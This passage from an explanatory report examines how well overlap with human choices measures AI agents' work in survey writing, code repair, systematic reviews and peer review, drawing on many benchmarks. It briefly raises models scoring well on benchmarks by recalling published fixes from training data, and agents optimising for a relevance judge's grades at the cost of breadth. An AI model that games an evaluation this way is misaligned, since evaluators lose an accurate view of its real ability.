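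All eight reviews were cautious about how well the programmes worked, and most found the evidence limited or lacking. This suggests that reviewers can select different evidence and still reach the same conclusion. But agreement was fairly easy to reach here, because when a body of evidence is weak, a careful reviewer will call almost any selection from it weak. Woodman and colleagues mention two reviews of childhood obesity programmes that asked a similar question but came to very different conclusions.

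Reviewers who included the same study did not always use it in the same way. One review credited the Stanford Five-City Project, a large health campaign in California, with modest positive effects on physical activity, while another found "little, if any, impact". The two reviews drew on different publications from the project. An overlap score would still count the project as a match between them.

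In *SURVEYFORGE*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) provide a human benchmark for survey-writing agents. They collected about 100 human-written surveys on ten computer science topics and pooled the references for each topic into lists of 330 to 994 papers. Human surveys scored 0.63 on reference coverage, which is the share of a survey's own references that appear in the pool (precision), not the share of the pool that the survey cites (recall). So 37% of the references in a typical human survey were outside the pool.

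A survey would score 1.0 if all its references were in the pool. The human figure therefore makes sense only if Yan and colleagues left the scored surveys out of the pool or lost some references when matching titles, and they don't say which. If they lost references, the figure understates human agreement.

AI systems scored between 0.20 and 0.46. The best result, from SurveyForge with the DeepSeek-V3 model, is less than half of a perfect score but 72% of the human figure. Correcting for chance makes no difference here, because random papers from the system's database of 600,000 would almost never be in the pool, though random papers on the right topic would do better. Matching a pool is much easier than matching one survey, because a paper counts if any of several teams cited it. A system that reached 0.63 would match human precision but could still miss most of the papers that a particular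 expert considers essential.

### Vague instructions and differences in taste

People can choose differently because they understood the task differently or because they disagree about what matters. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding and give the agent a fairer test. If experts still disagree when given the same clear instructions, the evaluator needs choices from several experts to find the core content.

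Kryściński and colleagues' experiment suggests that vague instructions cause much of the disagreement, since giving workers three questions roughly doubled the F1 between them on the same articles. But whoever wrote the questions had already made part of the selection. They asked about the owner of the stadium letters because they thought the owner mattered, and another worker might have asked about the price. The experiment shows that people agree more on where to find the answer to a question than on which questions to ask. An evaluator can still give the agent the same questions and compare it with a higher and more informative human ceiling.

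The subject of a video can have a similar effect. Viewers in Otani and colleagues' study preferred KTS segments for videos with a notable event, and segments of equal length for videos of long activities such as scuba diving. When there is a notable event, the important part is fairly obvious, so an instruction to summarise the video is precise enough. For a long activity, the same instruction leaves almost every choice to the person making the summary.

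Experts also disagree when given the same instructions. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts to rate how important it was for a summary to answer each of 10 to 21 questions about a type of document. The average rank correlation between two experts varied greatly by field.

| Type of document | Experts | Average correlation |
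|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 5 | 0.60 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 3 | 0.46 |
| Related-work sections in computational linguistics | 5 | 0.26 |
| Discussion sections in astrophysics | 5 | 0.16 |

Trienes and colleagues think agreement was higher for meetings and clinical trials because those fields have conventions about what a summary should contain. All three physicians gave the highest rating to the question of which treatment a trial had tested. Two of the five astrophysicists gave the lowest rating to explaining a study's broader context, one of them because experts would already know it, while a third gave it 4 out of 5. They seem to have had different readers in mind, and an instruction naming the reader might have resolved the disagreement. The experts also rated questions for a whole type of document, and a question that matters for a theoretical paper may not matter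 for an observational one, so some of the disagreement may come from thinking of different papers rather than from taste.

Some disagreement arises because people are inconsistent in their own choices. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite an older study by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which people chose different sentences when they repeated the task later. To separate inconsistency from differences in taste and vague instructions, an evaluator could have the same experts do a task once with loose instructions and once with tight ones, then repeat the tight version a few weeks later. Differences between an expert's two attempts at the tight version would measure inconsistency. Any further disagreement between experts on that version would reflect taste, and the extra disagreement on the loose version would reflect vague instructions.

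For NewsAgent, the second journalist would need the same written instruction and first-hand material as the agent. A colleague who also knew the newsroom's readers and what it had published the day before might match the original article more closely, but the resulting ceiling would reflect knowledge the agent never received.

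## Coding agents, where success depends on finding particular files

A programmer fixing a bug usually has to change the particular code that contains the fault, whereas a journalist can often swap one background fact for another and still write a good story. If an online shop adds sales tax twice because of a mistake in the file that calculates prices, an agent that never opens that file is unlikely to fix the bug, however much other code it reads.

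Software repair also has a measure of output quality that doesn't depend on the reference. The main benchmarks use real bug reports and change requests, called issues, from projects on GitHub. An agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a set of edits, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both times. A patch resolves the issue if it passes all of them, even if it looks nothing like the human patch. Researchers can therefore check whether overlap predicts success without asking a person or an LLM to judge the patch.

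Overlap with human choices should help predict a coding agent's success if every successful fix requires a certain file, because an agent that misses the file will fail. But an agent that finds the file still has to write a correct edit, so low recall should predict failure better than high recall predicts success.

Average recall can also mislead, because a fix fails if the agent misses any file it needs. Suppose every fix needs four files. One agent finds all four on 75% of tasks and none on the rest, while another finds exactly three on every task. Both have an average recall of 0.75, but the second resolves no tasks.

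### How experts traced the code that a fix needs

The simplest reference is the list of files that the human patch edited. However, a programmer also has to read code that the patch doesn't change, such as a function that the edited code calls. *ContextBench* includes this code in its reference. Its tasks come from 66 projects in eight programming languages. For each task, an experienced developer started from the human patch and traced the functions, classes and variables that the edited code depends on. The developers were told to select only as much code as was needed to resolve the issue. This took about 40 minutes per issue, and the selections average four files and 460 lines.

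The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the selected code and had it write five patches. If at least one passed the tests, they accepted the selection as sufficient, and another developer removed anything that looked redundant. If all five failed, two more developers traced the code from scratch, and all three developers agreed on a final version. Some selections may therefore have entered the benchmark without a passing patch, since a model can fail on a hard issue even when it has all the code it needs.

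This procedure tests whether the selected code is enough, but not whether every part of it is necessary. *ContextBench* doesn't claim that its selections are the smallest possible. A direct test of necessity would be to remove one file at a time and check whether GPT-5 could still write a passing patch.

In some of the failures it describes, the agent does seem to have missed necessary code. In one, the web framework Django ignored a time-zone setting for several types of database. The agent OpenHands searched for a function name that appears only in the code for MySQL. It also saw folders for SQLite and Oracle, and reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it fixed only the MySQL code.

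In another case, the agent Prometheus had to change how a Python library handles web headers. It read two methods of the class that stores the headers, but not the method that creates a new instance. Its patch gave the class a kind of input the class can't accept, and 26 tests failed. File-level recall would still count the file that contains the class as found.

### Recall and F1 across agents and models

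*ContextBench* compares five agent designs, all using GPT-5, on 500 of the tasks. Each agent had to list the code its patch was based on before submitting the patch, and the scores compare this list with the reference.

| Agent design | Main way of finding code | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Basic terminal commands | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
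| Agentless | Fixed steps, with search by meaning | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special file-browsing tools | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file-browsing tools | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | A graph of how the code connects | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2% |

Across the five designs, the share of issues resolved correlates with recall at 0.86, with F1 at −0.09 and with precision at −0.20. The simplest design, mini-SWE-agent, had by far the highest F1 but resolved fewer issues than three of the others. Prometheus had the lowest precision but resolved the most issues.

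Five points are weak evidence, though. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.11 to 0.99 for the recall correlation and −0.90 to 0.86 for the F1 correlation. Excluding Agentless lowers the correlation with recall to 0.58 and the one with F1 to −0.93. The best and worst designs are also only 30 issues apart out of 500, and they differ in much more than how they search.

The results are similar for four language models working in the same agent, mini-SWE-agent. Their resolution rates correlate at 0.94 with file recall, 0.79 with file F1 and −0.82 with file precision. When the unit is a function or class instead of a file, the correlation with recall is almost unchanged (0.93), but the correlation with F1 is close to zero (−0.02).

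*ContextBench* describes the quality of an agent's retrieval as "a meaningful predictor of end-to-end performance". The recall figures fit this description, but they don't show that finding the code caused the success. As in DeepScholar-Bench, more capable models may do better at both parts of the task. The tasks also come from public benchmarks, so a model could do well on both parts by remembering a published fix from its training data.

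### Different patches for the same issue

Valid patches for the same issue needed nearly the same code, which suggests that a reference based on one patch is fair to agents that chose another. The researchers checked this on 82 tasks, each with two or three patches that passed the tests. They used the same method to trace the code each patch needed, then compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both selections divided by the number in either. The similarity averaged 0.95, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.98, which is far higher than the agreement among Voorhees's TREC assessors.

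But the patches in this check were "semantically equivalent", meaning they did the same thing with different code. Programmers can also fix a bug in different places. If a web form crashes when a date is missing, one programmer might make the form reject the entry, and another might make the database accept it. Both fixes could be reasonable, and they could require different files. The 0.95 shows that the reference depends little on how the programmer wrote a fix, but not that every good fix needs the same code. A stronger check would use passing patches that edit different files from the human patch.

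### Code that agents saw but left out

An agent can find the right code and then fail to use it. *ContextBench* recorded everything each agent opened and compared it with the list the agent gave before submitting. GPT-5 left out 18% of the reference code it had seen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 each left out about 43% and resolved the fewest issues. The omissions may help explain their lower success, although an agent can use code without listing it.

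Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A²Agent*, found the same problem in agents that only locate code and leave the repair to another model. In over 40% of the failures of each earlier method they examined, the agent had seen a correct location but left it out of its answer. Recall calculated from everything an agent opened would miss these failures because it measures only the search. Recall calculated from the final list also depends on whether the agent recognised what it had found.

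### Three hundred issues with equal amounts of code

An agent with high recall may simply have read more code. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this difference by limiting the competing methods to the same amount of code on each issue. The study used 300 recent issues, each from a different Python project. GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 received the issue and the code that one method had chosen, then wrote a single patch without access to anything else.

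Their method asks the model twice which files must change. It shows the full text of the files that both answers name and short excerpts from related files. They compared it with search tools, which rank code by how well it matches the issue, and with compressors, which start from a larger set of files and delete text until the rest fits.

| Code given to GPT-5.6 | Share of the human patch's files shown | Lines left unaltered | Patches that could be applied | Issues resolved |
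|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files the human patch edited | 97.0% | 100% | 97.7% | 49.3% |
| Files the model named twice, plus excerpts | 79.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 43.7% |
| SweRank, a trained search tool | 71.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 43.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, a compressor | 78.3% | 17.5% | 70.7% | 30.0% |
| Keyword search for code fragments | 58.3% | 100% | 86.7% | 29.0% |
| No code | 0% | n/a | 42.0% | 8.7% |

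Yang and colleagues then ran a regression on 3,298 combinations of an issue and a selection of code, using GPT-5.6's results:

$$\text{resolved}_{ic} = \alpha_i + 0.273\,\rho_{ic} + 0.146\,\varepsilon_{ic} - 0.030\,\log(\text{tokens}_{ic}) + u_{ic}$$

Here $\text{resolved}_{ic}$ is 1 if the model resolved issue $i$ with code selection $c$, and 0 otherwise. $\rho$ is the share of the human patch's files in the selection, $\varepsilon$ is the share of unaltered lines, and $u$ is the remaining error. Each issue has its own baseline, $\alpha_i$, so the regression compares selections for the same issue, and easy issues alone can't create the relationship.

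Showing all of the human patch's files, rather than none, is associated with a 27-percentage-point higher chance of resolving the issue (95% interval 21 to 33). This is much better evidence than a correlation across five agents, and it applies to individual tasks as well as system averages. However, the researchers planned the regression only after seeing their main results, and the methods may differ in ways the regression doesn't account for.

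With exactly the right files, and therefore perfect recall, GPT-5.6 resolved 49.3% of the issues, compared with 8.7% with no code at all. The files matter a great deal, but about half the issues remained unresolved even with them. Claude Opus 5 resolved 46.3% with the exact files and 13.0% without code. It did just as well (46.7%) with the files it had named itself, which covered only 84% of those in the human patches. Both models resolved some issues without seeing any code. They may have remembered some projects from training, or guessed what a short piece of code looked like.

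For the files that GPT-5.6 named itself, the results fit the idea that seeing the right code is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5.6 resolved 52% of issues when it saw every line that the human patch changed, 28% when some of those lines were missing, and none when it saw none of the files that contained them, though only about 4% of issues were in this last group. Claude's results fit less well, since it resolved 47% of issues when it saw every changed line and 49% when some were missing.

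One reason may be that a model can resolve an issue without seeing all of the changed lines. SweRank's selections included every changed line on only 39% of issues, compared with 70% for the files GPT-5.6 named, yet the model resolved almost as many issues with SweRank. Many of the lines SweRank left out seem to have been outside functions, such as imports and constants. This supports the view that an evaluator should separate core content from the rest, even in software repair.

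### High recall with damaged code

LLMLingua-2 shows how an agent can have high recall and still fail. It kept about as many of the right files as the best method in the comparison, but it deleted words and punctuation inside them. A patch has to quote the lines it replaces, and the edit can't be applied if the quotation doesn't match the file. Of the 48 issues that GPT-5.6 resolved with intact files but not with LLMLingua-2's version, 28 failed for this reason.

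One issue was about error messages that lacked the letter "f", which goes before a piece of text to tell Python to fill in the values of variables. The compressor kept the correct file but deleted other f's and quotation marks from it. GPT-5.6 then tried to replace a line that didn't exist. When given the intact file, it fixed the bug.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of damaged text by deleting 20% of the tokens in every line of the files their own method had chosen. The share of patches that could be applied fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, and the share of issues resolved fell from 43.7% to 34.0%. File-level recall stayed the same, because a chosen file counts in full even when its text is damaged.

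### Why recall predicts better than precision

A model that doesn't see a necessary file often can't write a correct fix, but it can ignore an irrelevant file, though reading it takes some time and tokens. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which files to show GPT-5.6 in full. The model resolved more issues when recall, the share of necessary files included, was higher, but not when F1, which also penalizes irrelevant files, was higher.

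| Files shown | Files per issue | Precision | Recall | F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, shortened | 1.69 | 0.696 | 0.608 | 0.600 | 42.7% |
| Named in both of two answers | 1.71 | 0.705 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 43.7% |
| One answer in full | 3.40 | 0.367 | 0.650 | 0.430 | 46.3% |
| Named in either of two answers | 2.23 | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.596 | 47.7% |

The full answer has by far the lowest F1 but the second-highest share of issues resolved. The differences in the share resolved are small, and the selections with higher recall also contained more code. Claude Opus 5 resolved more issues with the shortened answer (48.3%) than with the full one (43.0%), so extra files may make some models perform worse.

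Some files that lower an agent's precision are useful. A human patch records what the programmer changed, not everything they read. An agent might open a test to learn what a function should return, or look at how another part of the project handles the same problem. Qin and Xie do not use the share of unlabelled material as a main score in Agent Retrieval Bench because it could count useful but unlabelled files as waste. Their measure with a token limit penalizes an extra file only for the space it takes up. *ContextBench* reports precision but warns against reading it as a strict penalty for code that might also help.

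In a small experiment, Qin and Xie gave an agent some files at the start of each of 45 tasks and then let it search for more. With no starting files, it found at least one reference file on 51% of tasks. With random files from outside the reference, it did so on 73%, but it also made more than twice as many tool calls, so the random files may have helped only by making it search for longer. Qin and Xie ran each task once per condition, and the agent didn't write patches. They say that F1 for files is no substitute for a repair that passes tests, and that finding a reference file is often necessary but not sufficient.

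F1 can still predict success well when only the choice of code varies. Kim, Bae and colleagues used five methods to locate code for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 issues checked by people. They passed the locations each method chose to the same repair system.

| Method of locating code | File F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| RepoSearcher | 0.293 | 26.8% |
| CoSIL | 0.327 | 27.6% |
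| Agentless | 0.447 | 29.1% |
| LocAgent | 0.491 | 31.8% |
| A²Agent | 0.726 | 38.1% |
| Exact locations from the human patch | n/a | 45.9% |

The correlation between F1 and resolution across the five methods is 0.99. The table doesn't give recall, but when RepoSearcher used a larger model, its file recall was 0.89 and its precision only 0.20. If its answers here were similar, high recall was not enough for it to do well. A fixed repair system has to work with the list it receives, and a long list can make its repairs worse by including irrelevant files or filling its context window.

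Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeScout* that precision matters more than recall when the list of files is only a starting point. A repair agent can usually find a missing file with a few more searches, but irrelevant code stays in its prompt. This is compatible with the correlations in *ContextBench*, which measures recall at the end of the work, when the agent can no longer look for what it missed.

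### Training agents to find the files people edited

Several research groups now use overlap as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Sutawika and colleagues trained agents to search a project with ordinary terminal commands and then list the code that needs editing. The main reward compared this list with the human patch and added up three F1 scores, one each for files, modules (such as classes) and functions. They left out issues whose fix creates a file, because an agent can't be expected to guess the new file's name.

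Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's file F1 on SWE-bench Verified from 0.43 to 0.69. Nearly all of the gain came from precision, which rose from 0.36 to 0.71, while recall fell from 0.71 to 0.69. The model mainly learned to leave out files that the human patch didn't edit. Sutawika and colleagues then gave its answers to two repair agents.

| Locations given to the repair agent | Issues resolved, smaller agent (Qwen3 4B) | Issues resolved, larger agent (Qwen3-Coder 30B) |
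|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 45.2% |
| From the trained model | 17.2% | 46.0% |
| From the human patch | 19.6% | 52.0% |

The smaller agent gained 3.8 percentage points, more than half of what the exact locations would have given it. The larger one gained only 0.8 points, or four issues out of 500, which could easily be chance. It can presumably find most of the same code itself. It did gain 6.8 points when given the exact locations, so a more accurate model might help it too.

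Kim, Bae and colleagues also trained A²Agent on overlap with the human patch, and added a reward for keeping the correct locations it had seen. A²Agent led to more resolved issues than any other method in the comparison above, but it also has different search tools, so training may not explain the whole gain. Neither study compares how well the same repair agent does with a model's answers from before and after training, which would isolate the effect of the reward.

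Other studies support the link between better localization and more successful repairs, though not the value of training in particular. *IssueExec* (2026) replaced only the part of Agentless that locates code, using tests to trace where each issue arises, and the share of issues resolved rose from 32.0% to 37.7%. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025), six methods passed their results to the same repair system, and they ranked in the same order by localization accuracy as by issues resolved. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) reports that another study, Loc2Repair, also resolved more issues with several repair models when it added a separate step for finding files.

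If recall matters more for a particular repair agent, the reward can reflect that. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compares F1 with F2, a version that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{4 \times \text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

An agent with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has an F2 of 0.83. An agent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has an F2 of 0.56. F1 is 0.67 in both cases.

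| Training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model | File precision | File recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.485 | 0.717 |
| With an F1 reward | 0.648 | 0.727 |
| With an F2 reward | 0.470 | 0.758 |

The F1 reward mostly raised precision, and the F2 reward raised recall but left precision low. Giving both models' answers to the same repair agent would show whether higher precision or higher recall helps the agent resolve more issues.

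One advantage of rewarding overlap is that Sutawika and colleagues didn't have to install each project's software or run its code during training, as a reward based on tests would have required. But an agent that finds a valid fix in a different file gets no credit for that file, even though a reward based on tests would accept the fix.

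## Whether choices missing from the human reference are mistakes

Software tests can show that a choice missing from the human reference is acceptable, but literature searches and peer reviews have no equivalent. In the opening example, Agent A had a precision of 0.60 because two of its five background facts were not in the journalist's article. If an editor checked both facts and approved them, a fairer figure would be 1.00.

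An evaluator can make this correction whenever someone has checked the items independently. Let $p$ be ordinary precision, $v_m$ the share of matched items that are valid, and $v_u$ the share of unmatched items that are valid. Then

$$\text{Corrected precision} = p\,v_m + (1-p)\,v_u = v_u + p\,(v_m - v_u)$$

Corrected precision equals ordinary precision when every match is valid ($v_m = 1$) and every unmatched item is a mistake ($v_u = 0$). If the two rates are the same for every agent, the second form of the equation shows how much corrected precision rises with ordinary precision. For example, if 90% of matched items and 30% of unmatched items are valid, an agent that raises its ordinary precision from 0.4 to 0.6 raises its corrected precision from 0.54 to 0.66. If 85% of unmatched items are valid instead, the same improvement raises corrected precision only from 0.87 to 0.88.

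### Papers that the authors didn't cite

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, dispute treating a paper's reference list as the ground truth for literature search. They built a system to find papers that each of 250 computer science preprints from June 2025 should cite. A language model writes search queries, scholarly databases return the first candidates, and the system then follows those candidates' reference lists for up to three steps. It ranks all the candidates by comparing each one with the full text of the preprint. This task is easier than most literature searches, because an agent that is still researching a topic would have no finished text to compare with.

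The rankings look poor when judged against the authors' reference lists. The best ranker uses embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) from the Qwen3 family of models. Only 16.8% of its top 20 suggestions and 8.0% of its top 100 were in the reference list. The reference lists averaged about 37 papers, counting only those on the preprint server arXiv.

Sahu and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade how relevant each human reference was to the paper that cited it. The model also graded an equal number of top suggestions from each ranker, because a longer list would have included more weak suggestions. Grades ran from 0 to 5, and a 3 meant the graded paper covered significant aspects of the citing paper's field. The mean grades below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

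| Source of the list | Graded 3 or higher | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 51.4% | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 86.0% | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 embeddings combined with a model's arguments for and against citing | 87.8% | 62.4 |
| A model's arguments for and against citing | 62.1% | 45.6 |
| Database search without ranking | 2.3% | 17.3 |

The judge must have accepted most of the papers that the authors had left out. If about 17% of the Qwen3 list matched the human one and the judge accepted all of those, it also accepted roughly 83% of the unmatched papers, though this is approximate because the lists varied in length. Using the judge's grades instead of matching raises this ranker's precision from no more than about 17% to 86%, while the human lists would have a precision of only 51%.

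The size of the gap between authors and rankers depends heavily on the passing grade. The judge gave 38.2% of human references a 2, meaning they treated the citing paper's subject as a secondary element. Only about 10% got a 0 or 1, so if a 2 were enough to pass, about 90% of human references would pass, compared with 98% or more of the suggestions from the two best rankers. Suggestions from the ranker that relied only on arguments also had a lower mean grade than the human references, even though more of its suggestions reached a 3.

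### Citing a paper for reasons other than its topic

A good citation can be on a different topic from the paper that cites it. One preprint in the study, about long-term safety risks from language models, cited PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The judge gave this reference a 1 because a software library doesn't address AI safety. That is true, but readers who want to repeat the work may need to know which software the researchers used, and PyTorch's developers deserve the credit. In other preprints, the judge gave a 0 or 1 to the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, cited in a study of surgical videos, and to the paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for training neural networks.

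Sahu and colleagues accept that authors have good reasons for such citations, but find it harder to defend that "citations of this kind" make up nearly half of the human lists. However, all 18 of their examples got a 0 or 1, grades that make up only about a tenth of the human references. Most papers in the low-scoring half got a 2, which means the judge considered them partly relevant. Some of those may also be tools or general background, but the examples don't show that.

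Authors also cite themselves and people they know. In the study, 5.1% of human references shared an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2% of the best rankers' suggestions. Including papers by anyone who had ever published with one of the authors raises the figures to 12.2% and about 7%. Sahu and colleagues present this as part of the explanation for the relevance gap. But human references that shared an author with the citing paper had a mean grade of 56.1, above the human average of 51.2, so removing them would slightly lower that average. Researchers may well cite themselves too often, but self-citation can't explain why the judge gave their lists low grades.

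### Whether a relevance judge is a fair arbiter

The judge and the rankers both compared the full text of the citing paper with the title and abstract of the candidate, so the rankers chose papers by roughly the standard the judge used to grade them. The citing paper's authors chose papers to support particular sentences, but the judge didn't know which sentence a reference supported. Sahu and colleagues suggest including the text around each citation in future work, as the survey benchmark SurGE already does when it checks unmatched citations.

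They also didn't compare the judge's grades with human ratings, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A single model may consistently grade background papers too low, or grade papers that share vocabulary with the citing paper too high.

Grading papers one at a time also hides repetition. Thirty papers that report the same finding could all get a 5, although a literature review needs only a few of them. Sahu and colleagues measured variety separately, with a score that gives less credit to each additional paper from a group of similar papers. In the top 100 suggestions, the Qwen3 ranker scored much higher on relevance than the ranker that relied only on arguments (57.6 against 39.8) but lower on variety (65.3 against 79.7). An agent that aims only for high grades from a relevance judge could therefore produce a narrow bibliography.

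The judge's grades are still good evidence against the assumption that papers missing from a reference list are irrelevant. They don't show that the authors should have cited those papers, or that the references with low grades were mistakes. Specialists could test both claims by reading a draft alongside a mixed list of references, without knowing who chose each one, and deciding which to keep within a fixed limit. Until someone does this, it is sensible to follow Sahu and colleagues' recommendation to report recall, relevance, variety and closeness to the authors separately, and to treat none of them as the true measure of a bibliography.

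### Studies that systematic reviewers missed

Checking an unmatched item is easier when the task has explicit rules for what belongs. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance which studies are eligible, for example only randomised trials of a certain drug in adults, and then try to find all of them. If a study missing from their list meets the rules and was available when they searched, they should have included it.

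*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a workflow in which language models decide which studies are eligible and extract their data. The researchers first tested its choices on 32,357 records from five published reviews, using the review authors' decisions as the reference. The system accepted 96.7% of the studies the review authors had included and rejected 97.9% of the others. Graduate-level human researchers accepted 81.7% and rejected 98.1%.

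The human researchers therefore missed almost a fifth of the studies that the original authors had included. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues found a similar result with reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The best human result was finding 77.5% of the included studies. If trained people miss this many eligible studies, the original authors probably missed some too.

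Even a very accurate system can have low precision on this task because eligible studies are so rare. Suppose 100 records in 10,000 belong in a review. A system with otto-SR's accuracy would accept 97 of them, along with about 208 of the other 9,900. Its precision would be 97 out of 305, or 0.32, so about two thirds of its choices would count as mistakes. If 50 of those 208 were eligible studies that the original authors had overlooked, its corrected precision would be 0.48.

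The researchers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the Cochrane authors' 64, and in the typical review it didn't wrongly exclude any. If the 114 include nearly all of the 64, otto-SR's precision against the Cochrane authors' choices would be about 64 out of 114, or 0.56. But if all 114 are eligible, this number is the Cochrane authors' recall against the larger set, and it is below 1 because they missed studies, not because otto-SR made mistakes.

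Some of the 50 additional studies may not be omissions by the authors either. An update looks for studies published after the original search, and the authors couldn't have included those. The total of 114 also doesn't show how many ineligible studies the system proposed, so its true precision could be well below 1.

With the new results, two of the 12 reviews gained a statistically significant effect and a third lost one. This suggests that unmatched choices can affect a review's conclusions, which matters more than whether they are formally eligible. However, a very small change in the data can move a result across the threshold for significance. The new analyses also used data that otto-SR had extracted, so some of the changes could come from different readings of the same studies.

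### Who checked the additional studies

The otto-SR researchers have changed their claims as they revised their work. The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, shows the abstract of the first version, from June 2025. According to that abstract, the system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had "likely missed", and language models can conduct reviews autonomously and with "superhuman performance". The abstract doesn't mention any human check of the additional studies.

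In May 2026, Cao, the lead researcher, presented a conference abstract with the same title as the preprint. It gives the totals of 114 and 64 instead of the median. Like the preprint, it describes the performance as superhuman and doesn't mention a human check. The totals give a rather different impression from the median. Fifty additional studies across 12 reviews is an average of about four per review, so if the counts are comparable, a few reviews account for much of the total.

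According to the preprint's revised abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the new meta-analyses used results that people had verified. The abstract no longer uses the words "autonomously" and "superhuman". The human review makes the eligibility of the additional studies more credible, but it also means that otto-SR and human reviewers produced the final result together. The abstract doesn't identify the reviewers or say whether they knew which studies otto-SR had chosen. If they did, they may have been inclined to accept its choices. The researchers did use blinded adjudication to set the correct answers for data extraction.

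Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, the developers had not publicly released the system as of 2026.

### Criticisms that no human reviewer made

Peer review has no eligibility rules, but a specialist can check whether a criticism of a manuscript is right. In a study of AI reviewers by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists did this for 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They spent 469 hours on the ratings, and each rated papers in their own field.

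The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-point scale. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence. The same standard applied to human and AI criticisms, so an AI criticism could count as good even if no human reviewer had made it, and a human criticism could fail.

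| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human did, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on fully positive criticisms by more than chance would explain, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer. The AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms probably helped them, because human reviewers had no limit and often included minor points.

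One AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human recovered 25.8%. The AI reviewers therefore matched the second human's recall, while making about half as many criticisms per review. The AI reviewer was more likely than the second human to criticise the same part of a paper as the first human (64.2% against 43.8%), but it often found a different fault there.

With 25.8% overlap, ordinary precision measured against one colleague would count about three quarters of a human reviewer's criticisms as mistakes. Yet even the lowest-rated reviewers were correct 79.1% of the time. If every criticism that matched a colleague's was correct, about 72% of the unmatched ones must have been correct too. The assumption that unmatched choices are mistakes therefore fails even for human experts.

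Of the AI criticisms, 74.0% matched at least one criticism from the paper's human reviewers, and 26.0% matched none. The unmatched share depends on the number of reviewers, which was usually three. If each of three reviewers had the same independent chance of matching an AI criticism, that chance would be about 36%, so comparing against only one human review would leave 64% of the same criticisms unmatched.

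The scientists rated 54.8% of the matched AI criticisms as fully positive and 48.1% of the unmatched ones. Nearly all of this gap comes from the difference in significance described earlier, since the two groups were about equally likely to be correct and 93% of each had enough evidence.

The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the LLM judge accepted some false matches. Each AI criticism was compared with about 25 human ones, so if the judge's errors were independent, a criticism with no real counterpart would more likely than not get at least one false match. Correcting the overall percentages can't identify which individual matches are false, so the matched group probably still includes some criticisms that belong in the unmatched group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

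One of the unmatched criticisms shows what a human panel can miss. GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper on using neural networks to calculate how electrons behave in solids. It compared a formula in the text with the submitted code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the calculation the researchers had run. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and said that reading code took too much time to do regularly.

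Another AI criticism was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper covered that correction in an equation and several lines of text. Under ordinary precision, GPT-5.2's discovery would count as a mistake, while Claude's error would count as a success if a human reviewer had made the same one.

### Precision with valid unmatched criticisms included

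Kim and colleagues' figures make it possible to calculate precision in several ways for the same set of AI criticisms.

| What counts as a success | Precision |
|---|---|
| Any criticism that matches a human one | 74.0% |
| Any match, plus unmatched criticisms that are correct | 95.3% |
| Any match, plus unmatched criticisms that are fully positive | 86.5% |
| Correct criticisms, matched or not | 83.7% |
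| Fully positive criticisms, matched or not | 53.1% |

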